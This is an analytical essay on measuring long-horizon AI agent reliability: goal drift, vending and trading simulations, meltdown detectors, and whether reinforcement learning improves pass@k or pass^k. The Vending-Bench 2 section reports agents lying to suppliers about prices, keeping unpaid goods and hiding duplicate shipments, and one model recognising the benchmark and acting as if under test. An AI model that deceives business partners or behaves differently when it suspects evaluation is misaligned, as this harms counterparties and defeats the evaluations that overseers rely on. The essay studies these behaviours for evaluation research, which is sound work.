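In both METR's suite and the study by Khanal and colleagues, a task that takes a person eight hours probably requires more specialised knowledge than an eight-minute task and has more ways to go wrong at the start. A drop in success on longer tasks therefore can't, on its own, show whether the agent became less reliable over a long run or met a problem it could never have solved.

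Some results point to the second explanation. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues read this as a sign of accumulating errors, but it looks more like difficulty from the start, because the subtasks are ordered from easiest to hardest and an agent that can't complete the first has had the least time to accumulate errors. The tasks that GPT-5 always failed also suggest difficulty from the start, because random errors wouldn't make the same task fail every time.

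Outside software, the time a task takes humans can also be a bad measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success, one on understanding videos and the other on a broad range of economically relevant work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

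METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. The researchers also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If the long tasks in a suite are also the ones that need judgement, a low score on them may have little to do with their length.

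Joining short tasks together is only a partial solution. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. In METR's view, a task is long because later work depends on what the agent learned earlier, as when each fix to a complex system reveals a new fault.

A better test keeps the task the same and varies how much of it the agent has to do. The evaluator completes the first half correctly and saves the environment. Some runs then start from the beginning, while others start from the saved midpoint, with notes on what the first half established. If the agent also fails when it starts halfway, the second half is hard for it. If it succeeds from there but fails in full runs that reached the same correct midpoint, something about the long run caused the failure, such as a crowded history or a detail the agent forgot.

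## Checking whether an agent keeps to its goal during a long run

Suppose two agents each run a shop for 100 days and earn $1,000. One earns $10 every day. The other earns $20 a day for 50 days and then stops restocking the shelves. Their final scores are equal, but only the first agent is likely to earn anything over the next 100 days.

To find such a change, an evaluator can divide each run into windows of, say, 30 simulated days or 50 steps, and score the same behaviour in each. For a shop, the evaluator might measure the share of days with stocked shelves, the number of orders and the price paid per item. The evaluator should choose the windows before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough windows will find a bad one by chance. The evaluator should also report runs that end early separately, because when failing runs drop out, the average of the remaining ones can rise even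 though no agent has improved.

### Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business in which each day's work is simple but the business goes on for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It looks for wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and sends a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a program calculates sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. In most of the experiments, the agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes in three kinds of database.

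A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock. Each model made five runs, and one person did the task once, for five hours.

| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
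| Person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, but its net worth rose in only three of five runs, and it sold nothing in at least one. An agent that never trades loses only $2 a day, so a final net worth a little under $500 could mean slow trading or a complete breakdown.

The breakdowns often began with a small misunderstanding. In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also thought that ten days without sales would end the business. It wrote to imaginary executives, announced that the business had closed and, when it was still charged the daily fee, tried to contact the FBI. Other runs failed less dramatically. For long periods, o3-mini only waited for the next day without restocking or writing to suppliers,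 and its net worth fell at around day 150.

Average tool use also declined over time for every model. For Sonnet and o3-mini, Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the decline to runs ending on different days, which left fewer runs in the later averages. The curves for individual runs are therefore better evidence of a breakdown than the average.

### The second version

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a full simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and scores only the final bank balance. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers close, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

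GPT-6 Astra earns the most, averaging $15,515 over five runs with a published spread of ±$1,074. Claude Opus 5 earns more than GPT-5.6 Terra but has a much wider spread ($11,182 ± $2,094, compared with $7,343 ± $373). Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, which is far too little to establish which is better.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three models with six runs each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. If a model's runs have a standard deviation of about $1,500, the gap between Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 has a standard error of about $870, so their order could be due to chance. More runs would reduce that error, but a simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra.

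The balance measures business skill as well as coherence. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark's target as long-horizon reliability, but according to Andon Labs, the best models both use tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices. An agent that never loses track of its business but bargains badly will still get a low score. A simple program is a useful comparison. In *AutoVend* (2026), a related test in which agents manage a network of machines and pay for every restocking visit, a rule-based stock controller outperformed four of five agents.

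A high balance can also come from misconduct. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it invented the number, which separates lying from misremembering. The agents were told in the system prompt that they would be judged solely on their balance, so they were still pursuing the goal they had been given. In a different run, Opus 5.5 sent another supplier false prices on day 6, so the lying didn't only happen late in a run. Counting acts of misconduct in each window would show whether they become more common.

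In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on a benchmark in which AI agents run a vending machine for a year. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account that the model recognised the benchmark and recalled details of the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and a customer's complaint a test question. It also placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have made it cautious, though the account doesn't establish this. An agent that thinks it is being tested may not run a real business the same way.

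### Goal drift under pressure

Low profit is weak evidence that an agent has abandoned its goal, because poor bargaining could also cause it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation in which the choice of stocks serves one of two opposing goals, profit or low carbon emissions. The system prompt assigns the agent one of these goals. In each step, which represents three months, the agent sees new prices and decides what to buy and sell.

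In the pressure test, the agent receives news articles and stakeholder emails with arguments for the other goal over 30 steps, but never a direct instruction to switch. In the goal-switching test, the agent first follows the other goal temporarily, for up to 64 steps. It then has to notice that it has met a target and spend the last ten steps on its main goal.

The researchers calculate the share of available money that the agent puts into stocks that serve its main goal, written φ, and compare it with a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal:

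drift through action = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

If the agent invests 80% of its money in the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A second score covers failure to sell old stocks after the goal switches. With ψ as the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that served the temporary goal:

drift through inaction = max(0, ψ_test − ψ_baseline)

Both scores are averages over 20 pairs of runs for each of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Under pressure, with a prompt that only stated the goal, drift through action was 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding to the prompt that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all of this drift, so much of it may have come from uncertainty about whether the stakeholders' wishes counted.

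Goal switching was harder, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not drift through action in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly through inaction in the hardest tests. Across the models, drift was usually greater through inaction than through action, because agents bought the right new stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held.

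The action score accumulates over the run, so it reacts slowly to a late change. If an agent has the same budget at every step, and invests perfectly for 20 steps and entirely wrongly for the last ten, it gets 0.33, while the same calculation for the last ten steps alone gives 1. A high score also doesn't prove that the agent drifted, because it may have misread its goal from the first step. Comparing the scores for the first ten and last ten steps distinguishes the two cases.

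Setting negative values to zero also biases the average upward. If φ varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both kinds of run, an agent with no drift would still have an average drift score of about 0.03. Scoring one set of baseline runs against another would measure this false drift.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a score that can return to zero when an agent recovers:

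drift at step t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B

A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that oppose it, and B is the total budget. When the agent has invested everything, the score is the share of the budget in stocks that oppose the goal. Unspent money counts half, so an agent that holds only cash scores 0.5.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure, across ten seeds. GPT-4o mini, the only older model tested, did drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. All the newer models continued from the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might change the ranking.

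Part of this apparent drift came from the prompt. GPT-5-mini failed to recover fully when the instructions didn't say explicitly that it had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held, but it recovered every time when they did. An evaluator should therefore check that the agent understands the task before attributing drift to the length of the run.

The effect also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent's assigned goal was to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Drift was measured as the share of possible ordering mistakes present in the queue. Among the models that took over from GPT-4o mini in the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain why the models recovered better here.

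### The meltdown onset point

Goal-drift scores require the evaluator to know which actions serve the goal. *Beyond pass@1* proposes a detector that needs only the names of the tools. For each window of five calls, it computes the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each tool's share of the calls. Entropy is 0 when all the calls use the same tool and rises as they become more varied. The meltdown onset point is the first step at which H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

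On tasks that take a person over two hours, the detector found meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but in at most 4% of runs for each of the other eight models. These two models also had the highest partial-credit scores on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues explain that strong models attempt ambitious plans with many steps, which sometimes spiral out of control, while weaker models keep to simple routines. But Kimi K2.5 solved as many of these tasks as DeepSeek V3 and triggered the detector in only 4% of runs.

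With five calls, entropy can take only a few values, so it is easy to work out what the detector flags:

| Tools used in five calls | Highest entropy | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | No |
| Two | 0.97 | No |
| Three | 1.52 | No |
| Four | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five | 2.32 | Yes |

The detector therefore fires whenever an agent uses four or more different tools in five calls and the previous five calls were less varied. A programming agent might read five files, then list a directory, search the web for documentation, open a page, write a fix and run the tests. This is sensible work, but the entropy of its tool calls rises from 0 to 2.32, so the detector records a meltdown.

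The entropy measure also misses the breakdown most often described, in which an agent repeats itself. An agent that calls one tool again and again has an entropy of 0, as does a vending agent that only waits for the next day. Khanal and colleagues describe failing plans as repeated calls to the same tool with slightly different details, which would lower the entropy. The study also cuts off runs after repeated identical calls, which would end such loops early.

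The detector was meant to require a sudden jump in entropy, which would have filtered out some ordinary exploration, but the calibrated version sets the minimum jump to zero, so any rise is enough. The thresholds come from 1,590 runs on short tasks, and the researchers have not yet compared the detector's results with hand-labelled meltdowns. The 19% is better read as a measure of varied tool use, and it doesn't establish that strong models break down more often. The paper recommends giving a flagged agent a fresh context, which might interrupt good work.

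The evaluator could validate the detector by having people who don't know its verdicts label a sample of runs, then checking whether flagged runs fail more often than unflagged runs by the same model on the same task. A better detector would also record whether each call produced new information or completed part of the task, since exploration should do one or the other fairly often.

### Finding the cause of a change

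When an agent's behavior changes partway through a run, the first thing to check is the exact input the model received at that step. If the scaffold had cut the goal to make room for newer text, the agent didn't abandon it. If the goal was still there, the next thing to check is whether failures cluster around the point where the context window fills up. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between failures and a full context window in Vending-Bench.

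A long history can affect an agent even when it fits in the context window. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the temporary-goal phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so length alone explained little of the drift. When they instead kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's past actions with random text, drift rose with the number of replaced turns. They take this to suggest that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, similar to the self-conditioning in the running-sum task. However, an agent that copies random text can't trade at all, which is different from pursuing the wrong goal.

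Asking the agent to state its goal helps detect drift, preferably in a saved copy of the run so that the question doesn't remind the agent of its goal during the actual run. Arike and colleagues found that models that drifted more also stated the wrong goal more often. But a correct answer doesn't show that the agent is keeping to its goal, because several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal and still failed to act on it.

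The saved-midpoint test for long tasks can also show whether the environment changed, if a fresh copy of the agent starts at the point where the original's behavior changed. If the copy does equally badly, the environment may have become harder, for example because a supplier closed or winter reduced sales. If the copy does well, the cause lies in the original agent's history, and the agent may have formed a false belief rather than lost its goal. Sonnet's 18-day run went wrong because the agent thought its stock had arrived. The first correction to try would be telling it the true delivery date, and repeating the instruction to make money would probably have done little.

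## Testing whether reinforcement learning makes an agent more consistent

Reinforcement learning can raise an agent's average success rate by making it succeed more consistently on tasks it could already do sometimes, or by enabling it to solve new ones. The average alone doesn't distinguish between these, so an evaluator needs repeated runs from before and after training.

### The comparison

The evaluator runs the base model and the trained model many times on the same tasks, with the same scaffold, grader and interaction budget. None of the tasks should come from the training set. The table shows an invented base model and two possible results of training it.

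| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: solves six tasks in ten half the time and never solves the rest | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| Steadier: solves the same six tasks 90% of the time | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Broader: solves all ten tasks 54% of the time | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Both trained agents have the same pass@1. If pass^k rises while pass@k at large k stays the same, training made the agent more reliable on tasks the base model could already solve in some attempts. If pass@k at large k rises, the trained agent solves tasks that the base model didn't solve in k attempts. Real training can produce a mix of these two effects.

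Pass@k with a small k can't show that training has made an agent newly able to do a task. If training raises the agent's success rate on a task from 5% to 20%, pass@5 rises from 23% to 67%, even though the base model could already do the task. Even 64 failures in a row don't prove that an agent can't do a task, because an agent with a 1% success rate would fail all 64 runs 53% of the time.

Many training papers publish pass@k but not pass^k. For k = 2, a reader can calculate the missing score:

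pass^2 = 2 × pass@1 − pass@2

For larger k, the calculation needs every value from pass@1 to pass@k:

pass^k = Σ (−1)^(j+1) × C(k, j) × pass@j, with j running from 1 to k

Both formulas also work for averages over a benchmark. The second one multiplies rounding errors, so it needs precise figures when k is large.

### From mathematics to agents

The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds began with mathematics problems that models solve without tools. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k before and after training. Because the curves met at large k, the researchers concluded that training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce but does not add new ones.

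Agents might be different, because they can use the result of one action to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. They argue that no number of one-search attempts can replace the second search, so they measure pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run has an interaction budget of T. They use the usual estimator for pass@k, with a separate set of runs for each T.

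The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it a tool that returns one paragraph from a collection of ten. One copy of the model was trained with GRPO on 200 questions, using an outcome reward. Another copy was trained with supervised fine-tuning to imitate worked examples for the same questions.

The test had 100 questions of each of three kinds. Comparison questions need two separate searches, and linked questions need a second search that depends on the first. Mathematics problems served as a control, and the models had no tools or related training for them. Each model made 64 runs per question at each budget.

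### Five problems gained and one lost

These are the results on the linked questions with up to five searches:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73% |

Reinforcement learning made the agent slightly worse on a single attempt and slightly better over 64 attempts. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model never solved, and failed one that the base model solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks with linked steps.

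Five gains against one loss is weak evidence for that. If training had changed nothing, each of the six questions would have been as likely to be a gain as a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, the same trained model gained three and lost three. The supervised model, which had no mathematics training either, went from 84 solved problems to 89. That increase is small enough to be chance, yet it is larger than the net gain of four on linked questions.

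The result also depends on when training stopped. After 850 of the 1,000 training steps, the model solved 78 linked questions, only one more than the base model. On the comparison questions, the fully trained model also gained five and lost one, so the two sets together show ten gains and two losses. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is better evidence that training changed something, but it comes from a single training run and is no longer specific to linked searches.

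The results at smaller search budgets are evidence against the explanation based on linked searches. With one search, the base model solved 67 of the 100 linked questions at least once, so most of them didn't need two. The trained model solved 71 with one search. It therefore gained four questions even when linked searching was impossible, the same gain as when the agent could search five times.

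Reading the runs gives the best evidence on the other side. On all five newly solved questions, the base model found a useful first paragraph but failed to use it to write the right second search, while the trained model copied the key name into its next query. A small follow-up test would be to run the base model another 500 times on each of the five questions. If its true success rate on a question were 1%, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. This would take 2,500 runs, fewer than half of the 6,400 that each model made on the linked questions at a single budget.

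The fall in pass@1 is better established for these 100 questions, because it is measured over 6,400 runs per model and is more than three times its standard error. Zhai and colleagues don't report pass^k, but nothing here suggests that the trained model succeeds more consistently on linked questions. The agent's searches also became slightly more varied. Over 64 runs at a question, the base model used an average of 40 different query sequences and the trained model used 46.

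On comparison questions, training seemed to help only with the larger search budget. Pass@1 rose from 18.6% to 27.8% when the agent was allowed five searches, but fell from 31.6% to 29.9% when it was allowed two. The base model did much worse with five searches than with two, perhaps because it kept searching instead of answering, and training may have taught it when to stop.

Guessing can also raise pass@64. Without searching, the supervised model answered 67 of the 100 comparison questions correctly at least once, compared with 6 for the base model. Such questions often name both possible answers, so a model that always guesses will usually be right at least once in 64 attempts. For questions with few possible answers, the evaluator should check whether the successful runs found the evidence.

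Zhai and colleagues also suggest that training mainly improved how the agent reasons about what it finds, rather than what it searches for. They measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's successful runs, and it predicted the queries better than the reasoning. But queries mostly repeat names from the question or the last paragraph retrieved, so they would probably be easier to predict in the base model's own runs too. The researchers also had each model answer from its own search results and from the other model's. The four combinations scored between 13.0% and 14.8%, a difference of one or two answers.

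### Was supervised training the problem?

The sharpest contrast in the study is between the two trained models. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine linked questions that the supervised model missed, and missed only one that the supervised model solved. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Both models were trained on the same 200 questions, so Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method.

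The quality of the worked examples may matter just as much. The researchers built them from a template, already knowing the correct paragraphs, so the examples never showed an agent recovering from a bad search. After training on these examples, the model used only about 15 different query sequences per question.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, show how much such examples can matter. They taught models to solve mathematics problems with a tool that runs code, using either complete recorded runs or reasoning with tool calls inserted afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@32 of 48% on the AIME 2025 competition when trained on the recorded runs, compared with 26% when trained on the reasoning with inserted calls.

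Supervised training can also improve agents. Cho, Jeong and Park (2026), in *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale*, fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on simulated conversations. Its success rate on τ²-bench's telecom tasks rose from 22.8% to 42.1%, and they report that their models kept using tools correctly over repeated trials. To attribute steadier behaviour to reinforcement learning, researchers therefore need to compare it with supervised training on good examples.

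### A second study of tool use

Yu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the models they had fine-tuned on recorded runs. With two of their three training recipes, average success and pass@32 both rose. With the third, only average success rose. That recipe put a tighter limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability, and penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. The researchers think these limits stopped the agent from learning new ways to use its tool.

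This supports the idea that the training recipe affects whether an agent becomes able to solve new tasks. But AIME has 30 problems a year, so a rise of 10 percentage points in pass@32 is only three problems. The recipes also differed in several ways, including a penalty for very long answers, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

The choice of base model raises a bigger doubt. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 33% on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning and 71% after it. But the original model, before any fine-tuning, scored 63% without tools. Much of the gain may therefore have come from recovering an ability the model already had. When a model is trained in several stages, evaluators should also test the original model in the mode in which it performs best.

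### Training on business workflows

Li and colleagues used Thinkingbox, whose grader compares final database records, to train three Qwen models with GRPO on tasks that don't appear in the benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B performed best after training, and its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Scores improved in every kind of work, from a gain of 4 points in retail to almost 15 in the bank's IT support.

Before training, this model already had a pass@20 of 89%, but its published pass^20 was only 11%. Li and colleagues' table of repeated-run scores doesn't include the trained version, so it doesn't show whether pass@20 or pass^20 changed more with training.

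The published means and standard errors are enough to estimate pass^2 and pass@2. Multiplying the squared standard error by the number of tasks gives the variance of the observed success rates. Subtracting the run noise leaves τ², the variance of the true success rates. Pass^2 is then τ² plus the square of pass@1, and the identity above gives pass@2.

| Model | pass@1 before and after | Estimated pass^2 | Estimated pass@2 |
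|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52% → 61% | 38% → 51% | 65% → 71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% → 53% | 21% → 43% | 45% → 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6% → 13% | 2% → 8% | 9% → 19% |

For Qwen3.8-27B, pass^2 rose about twice as much as pass@2, and the chance that two runs of the same task end differently fell from about 27% to 20%. This is consistent with the model succeeding more reliably on tasks it could already do. Qwen3.5-9B gained more in pass@2 than in pass^2, as expected for a model that rarely succeeded.

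These estimates can't show whether Qwen3.8-27B became able to solve any of the 54 tasks it had never solved. Its pass@20 started at 89%, so that score could rise by at most 11 points, while pass^20 could rise by almost 90. To detect new abilities, an evaluator needs a benchmark with many tasks that the base model never solves, and needs to check that those tasks are solvable.

The choice of training tasks also favoured more consistent success. Li and colleagues first ran the base model on each candidate task to estimate its success rate. For Qwen3.8-27B, they kept the 187 tasks with estimated rates from 8% to 90%, so the model trained mainly on tasks where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

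### DeepSWE and its base model

DeepSWE is a version of Qwen3-32B trained with reinforcement learning for programming. Bjarnason and colleagues included both models in their repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified, using the settings recommended for each. In R2E-Gym, the scaffold used to train DeepSWE, pass@1 was 23.9% for Qwen3-32B and 34.4% for DeepSWE. In a simple scaffold that wasn't used in DeepSWE's training, it was 16.4% for Qwen3-32B and 31.4% for DeepSWE, so the gain doesn't come only from learning to use one set of tools.

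In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues plot Qwen3-32B's scores without giving the numbers, but pass@5 was never more than 24.9 points above pass@1 in any of their tests. Qwen3-32B's pass@5 was therefore at most 48.8%, so training raised pass@5 by at least 4 points.

The upper limit on Qwen3-32B's pass^5 is less certain. The model's score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs of the benchmark, which implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.10. Its pass^5 must therefore be at least about 10 points below its pass@1, or at most about 14%. DeepSWE's 15.5% is slightly higher, but ten runs give only a rough standard deviation. Pass@5 and pass^5 probably both rose, but these figures can't show which rose more. A higher pass@5 also wouldn't prove that DeepSWE solves problems its base model never could.

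Temperature also complicates the comparison. The recommended setting is 1.0 for DeepSWE and 0.6 for its base model, Qwen3-32B. At temperature 0 in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE solved 19.2% of the problems and the base model solved 22.3%. In the other scaffold, DeepSWE was still better by 4 points. Using the same temperature for both models can therefore be as misleading as using different ones. The safest approach is to test each model at several temperatures, use a separate set of tasks to choose the best temperature for each score, and also publish results at shared temperatures.

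Zhai and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 throughout and listed a temperature sweep among the most important next tests. Training can make a model's choices less random, which would raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 even if the model had learned nothing new.

### Why the last failures are hard to remove

An agent that succeeds 98% of the time has only a 67% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, a measure called pass^20. Raising its average success by one point, to 99%, raises pass^20 by 15 points, to 82%.

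GRPO is poorly suited to gaining that last point, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every run succeeds. With groups of eight, that happens 85% of the time at p = 0.98 (0.98⁸), compared with less than 1% at p = 0.5.

Developers often save computing time by removing such tasks. Yu and colleagues drop problems that the model solved in all or none of eight trial runs, and Li and colleagues replace groups in which every run got the same result. This is sensible for raising average success, but a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, Li and colleagues' threshold for "too easy", has a pass^20 of only 12%. The agent would still need a lot of training on that task to be useful to an airline that needs the same request handled correctly every day.

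### Training on a different score

Another option is to change what the training tries to maximise. Average success, pass@k and pass^k are all highest when p is 1, but they put different weights on improving tasks of different difficulty. The weight is the amount by which the score rises for a small increase in p:

- average success: 1
- pass@k: k(1 − p)^(k−1)
- pass^k: kp^(k−1)

For k = 8, the weights are:

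| Success rate p | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 6.9 | about 0 | 85% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.8 | about 0 | 43% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 1 | about 0 | 3.8 | 43% |
| 0.98 | 1 | about 0 | 6.9 | 85% |

Training on pass@8 concentrates on tasks that the agent rarely solves, and training on pass^8 on tasks that it nearly always solves. The size of an update also depends on how often successes and failures occur together, which adds a factor of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the task. With this factor, updates are largest at p = 0.5 for average success, 0.11 for pass@8 and 0.89 for pass^8.

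Several research groups have developed ways to train on pass@k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) compares them and proposes a new one. In the new method, a run's advantage is the average best reward across all groups of k runs that include it, minus the same average across groups that leave it out. A success on a rarely solved task gets a large advantage because most groups without it contain no success.

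On five sets of mathematics problems, this method improved pass@256 by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another, compared with an earlier method for the same objective. Each attempt was a single answer without tools, so the results don't show how well the method works for agents. The weights also give little reason to expect steadier success, since pass@k hardly rewards raising the success rate from 90% to 98%.

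The same calculation works for pass^k if the best reward in each group is replaced with the worst, which is 1 only if every run in the group succeeded. Suppose k is 4 and six of eight runs succeed. Each success gets an advantage of +0.14 and each failure −0.43. Ordinary GRPO gives +0.25 and −0.75, which is the same ratio. So when rewards are only 0 or 1, training on pass^k pushes the model in the same direction on each task as GRPO does, and changes only how much each task counts. With eight runs per task, a task with one failure counts twice as much as a task with two, and a task with fewer than four successes doesn't count at all.

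Many versions of GRPO divide by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, this division would restore the ordinary values and cancel the effect of the new objective, so a developer who tries the objective would have to leave the division out.

Training with a pass^k objective also can't correct a failure that never occurs in training. At a success rate of p = 0.98, every run would succeed in 85% of groups of eight, so those groups would provide no training signal. Using groups of 64 would reduce that share to 27%, but each group would require eight times as many runs.

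## Finding where in a run the gains appear, and training for steadier behaviour

A higher success rate after reinforcement learning doesn't show which actions improved. The trained agent may choose better at every step, or it may go wrong as often as before and correct more of its mistakes. The difference matters for an agent that sends payments, because it may not be able to undo a mistaken one.

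### Two models in the same state

To compare two models partway through a run, an evaluator saves the state at that point, including the agent's history, and puts both models in it. The evaluator then samples many next actions from each model and compares their average scores. Comparing actions from each model's own runs would be misleading, because an agent that starts badly faces harder choices later.

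Zhu, Jin and colleagues did this in 2026, in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training with an outcome reward. Half the states came from the base model's runs and half from the trained model's, and each model produced 16 actions per state. Two of their tasks have reliable scores for single actions:

- **FrozenLake** is a grid on which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. A program can calculate the exact value of every move, assuming perfect play afterwards. Each extra step to the goal multiplies the value by 0.95.
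- **DeepCoder-MT** is a set of programming problems. At each step the agent submits a program, sees the test results and can revise it. The score is the share of tests that the program passes.

The researchers also planted errors. On FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the resulting state if it was further from the goal. In the coding task, a smaller model altered the agent's program, and they kept the state if the new version passed fewer tests.

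| | Coding | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model's actions were better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after a planted error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base model's success when continuing from the error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's success when continuing from the error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Averaged over all states, the trained model scored no higher than the base model, and if anything slightly lower. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training mainly improved how the model recovers from errors and handles long runs.

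The continuation results are weaker evidence of better error recovery than they appear, because the trained model also succeeds more often from the start of a task. It would probably do better from a state without an error too. To isolate recovery, an evaluator should also run both models from the same states with the planted error removed and check whether the gap in success rate is smaller.

The trained model's advantage also grew as the run went on. In the coding task, this may be the same finding, since an agent usually reaches its eighth submission only if the first seven failed.

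### What a low step score means

A low step score doesn't always mean the agent made a bad decision. In the coding task, a failed submission only uses up one step, so an agent with ten steps can submit a rough program to find out what output the tests require. That program gets a low score even if the feedback leads to a correct one.

The FrozenLake score has a different weakness. It assumes perfect play after the move, so it does not reward staying away from holes. An agent that sometimes missteps may be right to take the longer, safer path, but every extra step lowers its score. The training reward did not penalize extra steps, because a success on the last permitted step counted as much as an early one.

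The safest reading is therefore that the trained model got less done per step. This doesn't necessarily mean its choices were worse for an agent with more steps than it needs.

The training curves fit this reading. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097. The researchers measured the step score by sampling eight actions in each of the same 512 saved states throughout training. Those states all came from the base model's runs, so the trained model had to continue histories unlike its own. That could explain part of the fall, but it can't explain all of it, because the step score stayed steady under a different training method tested on the same states.

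### Planted errors and natural ones

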